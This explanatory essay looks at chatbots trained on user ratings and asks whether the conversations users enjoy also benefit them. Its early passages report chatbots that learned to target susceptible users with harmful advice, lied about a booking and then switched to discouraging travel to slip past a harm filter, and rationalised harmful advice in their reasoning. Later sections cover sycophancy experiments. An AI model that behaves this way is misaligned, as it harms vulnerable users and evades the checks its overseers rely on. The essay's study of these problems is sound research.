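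A third option, which Nie and colleagues chose, is to use predicted thumbs only to select training examples. For each user's message, a model writes several replies, a reward model ranks them, and the best one joins the training data if its score is high enough. Predicted thumbs up count towards the ranking, but the later stage of reinforcement learning doesn't optimise for them directly. This should slow any drift, because the chatbot can only imitate replies that a model has already written and that also did well on other scores. It doesn't remove the incentive, though, since Han and colleagues' training also picked the best of four replies and still produced the goodbyes. Nie and colleagues don't report a comparison with optimising for predicted thumbs directly, so their choice rests on judgement.

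Correcting the reward may not be enough either. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so that emojis couldn't directly raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They conclude that the chatbot was copying and exaggerating the style of earlier messages, and they now clean up the conversations used in training too. The experiment couldn't rule out that the reward model also gave higher scores to the cheerful wording that tends to come with emojis.

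Williams and colleagues also tried adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to discourage people from travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

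The safety examples improved scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, but the therapy chatbot remained about as harmful as before. Even without the safety examples, the chatbot that had learned to target 2% of users scored no worse on these tests than the original model. Asking the chatbot to reason before answering didn't help much either. When a therapy chatbot was trained with 10% of users susceptible, it nearly always used its reasoning to justify the harmful advice as good for the user. To find such behaviour, a developer would have to examine replies from the same kinds of conversation that the chatbot trained on, and look separately at the users most likely to reward bad advice, because an average over all users would hide it.

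## Do users who enjoy a conversation also benefit from it?

Suppose a man quarrels with his sister and talks it over with a chatbot. It tells him he was right, which he likes, and he comes back the next evening. A month later he and his sister still aren't speaking, and he wishes he had apologised. He *enjoyed* the conversation, meaning that it felt good at the time, and his return is *engagement*. But he didn't *benefit*, which here means ending up better informed, or better off by his own later judgement.

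Users can also benefit from a conversation they don't enjoy. A student whose chatbot corrects every sentence of her French may find this tedious and stop using it after two weeks, but still do better in her exam.

Training a chatbot on user ratings increases whatever those ratings measure. Enjoyment, engagement and benefit often go together, but it still matters which one the ratings measure.

### What each signal records

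| Signal | What the user tells or shows the developer | When | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa star rating | How he or she feels about talking to the bot again | Right after the chat | Enjoyment and intended engagement |
| BlenderBot thumb | Approval or disapproval of one message | During the chat | Enjoyment, sometimes accuracy |
| Meta AI heart | A warm reaction to one message | During the chat | Enjoyment |
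| Another message within ten minutes (Meta's AI characters) | That he or she kept talking | Minutes later | Engagement |
| Retention on Meta AI | That he or she still uses the assistant | One to two weeks later | Engagement |

None of these signals measures benefit directly. A thumbs down for a "nonsensical or incorrect" reply comes closest, because the developer can learn from it that the bot misinformed somebody. But only a user who notices the mistake will give a thumbs down, and a user who believes a false answer may well give it a thumbs up.

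Alexa users are asked about wanting another conversation, which sounds like a measure of engagement, but people may not do what they say they want. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018) gives Amazon's figures for the first contest. Ratings from people who had talked to the same bot at least twice averaged 2.8 stars, compared with 3 for all users. Amazon picked the bots at random, so these people hadn't chosen that particular bot, but they had come back to the socialbots and were, if anything, slightly less satisfied than users overall.

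Ratings may also depend on how the question is worded. Amazon recruited more than 2,000 Alexa users to rate how engaging their conversations were, and the average score was only 2.4. Venkatesh and colleagues think people rate more strictly when they concentrate on one quality. The recruits may also have differed from people who try a socialbot out of curiosity.

### How builders checked their signals

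Amazon wanted automatic measures that could stand in for star ratings, such as the number of turns, the range of topics and the share of incoherent replies. Venkatesh and colleagues judged these measures by how well they agreed with people's ratings. This is a sensible way to find a substitute for ratings, but it assumes that ratings are the right standard.

They also recognized that a conversation might be long because the bot kept misunderstanding the user. After looking at a random sample, they decided that this hardly affected the figures. But in Fang's comparison of long Sounding Board conversations, unhappy users stayed about as long as happy ones, which is a reason to doubt that conclusion.

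To check Meta's signals against behaviour, Han and colleagues looked at which new Meta AI users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with each factor, and adjusted for factors such as how many prompts a person had sent on the first day.

| Rise of 10 percentage points in the share of first-day replies with | Change in the odds of staying |
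|---|---|
| a heart | +8% |
| a thumb up | +5% |
| a thumb down | −7% |

An 8% increase in the odds is modest. If half of new users would have stayed anyway, it raises the share who stay to about 52%.

However, a difference of ten percentage points in the share of replies that receive hearts is very large. Training the chatbot heavily on predicted hearts raised that share by less than 0.03 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, and the same relationship held for such small changes, the extra hearts would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%.

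The regression also can't show that hearts cause people to stay. Someone who likes the assistant from the start is likely both to send hearts and to come back. Han and colleagues adjusted for how much people used Meta AI on the first day, but that doesn't directly measure how much they liked it.

Hearts and thumbs down predicted retention about equally well, in opposite directions, so retention also wasn't a strong reason to prefer hearts. Meta had other reasons for choosing hearts, including that they are easy to interpret.

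The analysis does support a link between hearts and engagement. But people might return to an assistant because it solves their problems, or because it is pleasant company on evenings when they would otherwise have phoned a friend, and both count as retention. Han and colleagues call hearts a practical proxy and say they don't claim to optimise users' true satisfaction.

Engagement was the stated goal for Meta's AI characters. Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions they tested on the public after launch increased both of their measures of use, which they call breadth and depth. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Because these figures come from week-long A/B tests, they are much better evidence than the regression for the claim that a developer can get people to use a chatbot more. But the figures would be the same whether people were glad of the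 extra time they spent or regretted it.

### An experiment that measured both

Researchers have to measure something besides ratings to find out whether higher-rated conversations benefit users more. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in three experiments on advice about personal conflicts, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

In two of the three experiments, participants imagined being in a dilemma from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged that the writer was in the wrong. Each participant then read a reply that either sided with the writer or agreed with the forum users. In the other experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported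 two of the experiments, with 1,604 participants, in a preprint with the same title. The journal version adds one more and brings the total to 2,405 participants.

The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed people's answers on scales from 1 to 7, compared with the critical replies.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
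|---|---|---|---|
| How right they felt | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of coming back for more advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People gave better ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise or put things right. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, and often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Also asking users whether a chatbot was fair would therefore not solve the problem.

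An ordinary A/B test would have a good chance of detecting this 0.46 difference in quality ratings with only about 150 ratings per version. This estimate uses the earlier formula for star ratings and a standard deviation of about 1.4, inferred from the margins of error for the live chats. A company running the test would then probably launch the sycophantic version, unless it was also measuring something else.

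A rating can also rise because the user thinks better of the adviser, even if the advice has the same effect. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, an AI system wrote all the replies, but some participants were led to believe that a person had written them. These participants rated the same text 0.64 points higher for quality and said they were more likely to come back. But the researchers found no significant difference in how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends.

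A warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to either of those outcomes. Meta AI's tone became brighter when Meta trained it on hearts, but these results give little reason to think that the change harmed users' judgement, unless Meta AI also began agreeing with people more.

The sycophantic replies weren't unrealistically bad. In a separate test of 11 language models, Cheng and colleagues gave the models 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. (Their headline figure is that models affirm users "49% more often" than people do. This seems to mean percentage points, because the human rate on these posts was zero by selection.)

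The experiments have some important limits:

- **There was no neutral chatbot.** One version endorsed what people had done and the other disapproved. Part of the difference could come from the critical version making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.
- **The outcomes were mostly intentions, measured straight after the chat.** The researchers also had participants write to the other person in the conflict. 75% of those who got critical replies apologised or admitted fault in the letter, compared with 50% of those who got sycophantic ones. That is closer to behaviour, but nobody checked whether any real quarrel was made up.
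- **Nobody judged who was right in the real conflicts.** The forum's verdicts covered only the imagined ones. Some people in the live chats may have had good reason not to apologise, and for them the critical chatbot gave the worse advice.

The experiments show that users can give higher ratings to a chatbot that has a worrying effect on their judgement, but not that this happens in most conversations. Someone chatting about films with an Alexa socialbot risks much less harm.

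### Measuring outcomes over weeks

A single chat can't show whether talking to a chatbot leaves people lonelier. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person one of three ways of communicating with it and one of three tasks. Their measures, which included loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, are much closer to benefit than a star rating is.

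Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so by assigning people at random it can test whether one kind of chat is better for them than another, but not whether chatting is better than not chatting. People also chose how much to talk beyond the five minutes. If heavy users turn out to be lonelier, the chatbot could have made them lonely, or lonely people could be talking to it more.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to do a daily activity that didn't involve AI. The OpenAI and MIT trial had no such comparison. The researchers expected lonelier people to see the chatbot as more human over time, and they expected the chats to affect those people's relationships with others more as a result. If so, an average over all users could hide harm to lonely people, just as an average rating can hide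 a minority who were badly served.

A proper test of a reward would combine these methods. Researchers would train two chatbots that differ only in how much weight the reward gives to users' approval, randomly assign people to use one of them for several weeks, and collect both ratings and outcomes.

### The case for taking users at their word

Venkatesh and colleagues describe a chatbot as a system with no explicit goal beyond an interesting or enjoyable conversation. If that is right, a user who enjoyed talking about superheroes got everything the conversation was meant to provide, just as the audience at a comedy club can get what it came for without learning anything.

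This argument also has a moral side. It is paternalistic for a developer to overrule users' ratings in favor of his own idea of a good conversation, and that idea may suit his business. Paid annotators don't avoid the problem, since they follow guidelines written in advance. Han and colleagues argue that developers should serve the people who use the chatbot.

This is convincing for conversations with no later consequences. Advice is different, because the man who quarrelled with his sister can't say how the advice turned out until he has acted on it.

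Developers can also judge benefit without overruling anyone. If a developer asks the man a month later whether the conversation helped, the man is still the judge, and he knows more than he did that night. The charge of paternalism applies better to Cheng and colleagues, who treat willingness to apologise as good whether or not the participant would agree.

Many people wouldn't answer if asked to judge a conversation later, and those who did might be unusually pleased or angry, which brings back selection bias. The man might also never find out that his sister would have accepted an apology, and so go on thinking the advice was good. With factual questions, a developer can avoid this by checking the answers directly.

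It would also help to know what users wanted from the conversation. Venkatesh and colleagues observed that some Alexa users expected accurate answers, while others only wanted a friendly listener. Amazon asked both groups the same question at the end. If a bot listened well but got its facts wrong, a low rating from the first group and a high one from the second could both be fair.

### Whose interests does the reward count?

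The simplest reward based on ratings is their average:

J = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

Here r₁ to rₙ are all the ratings that users left. The formula looks neutral, but whatever it leaves out has a weight of zero. That settles several questions of value:

- **Only people who rate count.** Most of BlenderBot 3's users never left a thumb up or down, so what they thought could reach the reward only through a model's guess.
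- **Every rating has the same weight.** This isn't the same as giving every person the same weight, because someone who rates 20 messages has 20 times the influence of someone who rates one. A thumb up for a joke also counts as much as a thumb up for advice about medicine.
- **Later regret doesn't count.** The man's thumb up stays in the data after he has changed his mind.
- **People outside the conversation have no say.** His sister had more at stake than the chatbot did in anything it said about her, but she had no button to press.

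Developers can instead cap how many ratings each person contributes, or give more weight to subjects where bad advice does more damage. Filtering out trolls involves a similar choice, since the filters can also remove sincere dissenters. A safety reward gives people outside the conversation some protection, for instance by penalising insults aimed at a group, but it wouldn't penalise a polite reply that takes one side in a family quarrel.

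### What Amazon, Montreal and Meta disclosed

None of the three projects kept its method secret, but they were open about different things.

| | Amazon | Montreal (MILABOT) | Meta (BlenderBot 3 and 3x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users were asked | Exact question | Amazon's question | Buttons and the menu of complaints |
| Whose ratings counted | Rules against cheating, and a possible cap per user | Only first-time users in live tests | Share of users who rated, and the filters |
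| How ratings became a reward | Left to the teams | Full formula | Training method, with the number of thumbs and paid labels |
| Data that outsiders can reanalyse | Ratings went to the teams | – | About 6 million messages, with feedback |

The Montreal team disclosed its reward most exactly, publishing a formula from which readers can see even the advantage it gives to replies in short conversations. But publishing the formula doesn't explain why the reward is a good one.

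Researchers could also reanalyze the conversations Meta released. Those who think each person should count equally, for example, could try weighting the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that way, if the data show which ratings came from the same user.

### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard document for disclosing such choices. Developers already publish "model cards", which describe a model at one point in time. Gilbert and colleagues argue that this isn't enough for a system that keeps changing in response to its users, because each update can change how it affects people. A Reward Report includes a log of changes, which the developer is supposed to update for as long as the system is in use.

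The template has six parts: basic details, what the system is meant to optimise, whom it affects, how it works, how the developer tested it, and how the developer will maintain it. Several of its questions apply directly to ratings. The developer has to say which measures are part of the reward and which are only for oversight, whether the data could have sampling bias, whether anyone reweighted or discarded some of it, and how people can contest what the system does.

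Gilbert and colleagues wrote an example report on BlenderBot 3, with help from Meta's team. They found that Meta hadn't said how often it would retrain the model, how it would weigh users' feedback against paid labels, or what would make it take the chatbot offline. Users who objected to a message could vote it down or raise the matter on the project's public code page, where response times varied a lot. These options were not much help to people discussed in someone else's chat.

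The example also raises doubts about the feedback. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that users may rate only exceptionally good or bad messages, so BlenderBot 3 could be worse than its ratings indicate. But crowdworkers who later checked unrated messages judged most of them to be good. The menu of complaints also had gaps. If a reply was accurate, polite and on topic but still unnatural and off-putting, users could only choose "other".

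As of January 2023, the log listed no updates to the chatbot. In its later report on BlenderBot 3x, Meta partly answered the question of how to weigh feedback, at least for the reward model, which was trained on about four thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings for every paid label. A training method can't determine who at the company can veto a launch or shut a chatbot down.

The template asks how the developer measured each part of the reward and what biases might arise, but the example report on BlenderBot 3 leaves that entry blank. Outsiders can fill in only what a company tells them, and a company has little reason to volunteer an unflattering answer. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), an earlier policy paper, sets a long-term goal of making such reports part of certifying systems before and during use, which would give companies a reason to complete them.

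Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require tests for sycophancy before a chatbot's launch. A Reward Report could include the results among its oversight measures, along with a follow-up survey of users, although the template has no question specifically about whether people benefited from talking to the system.
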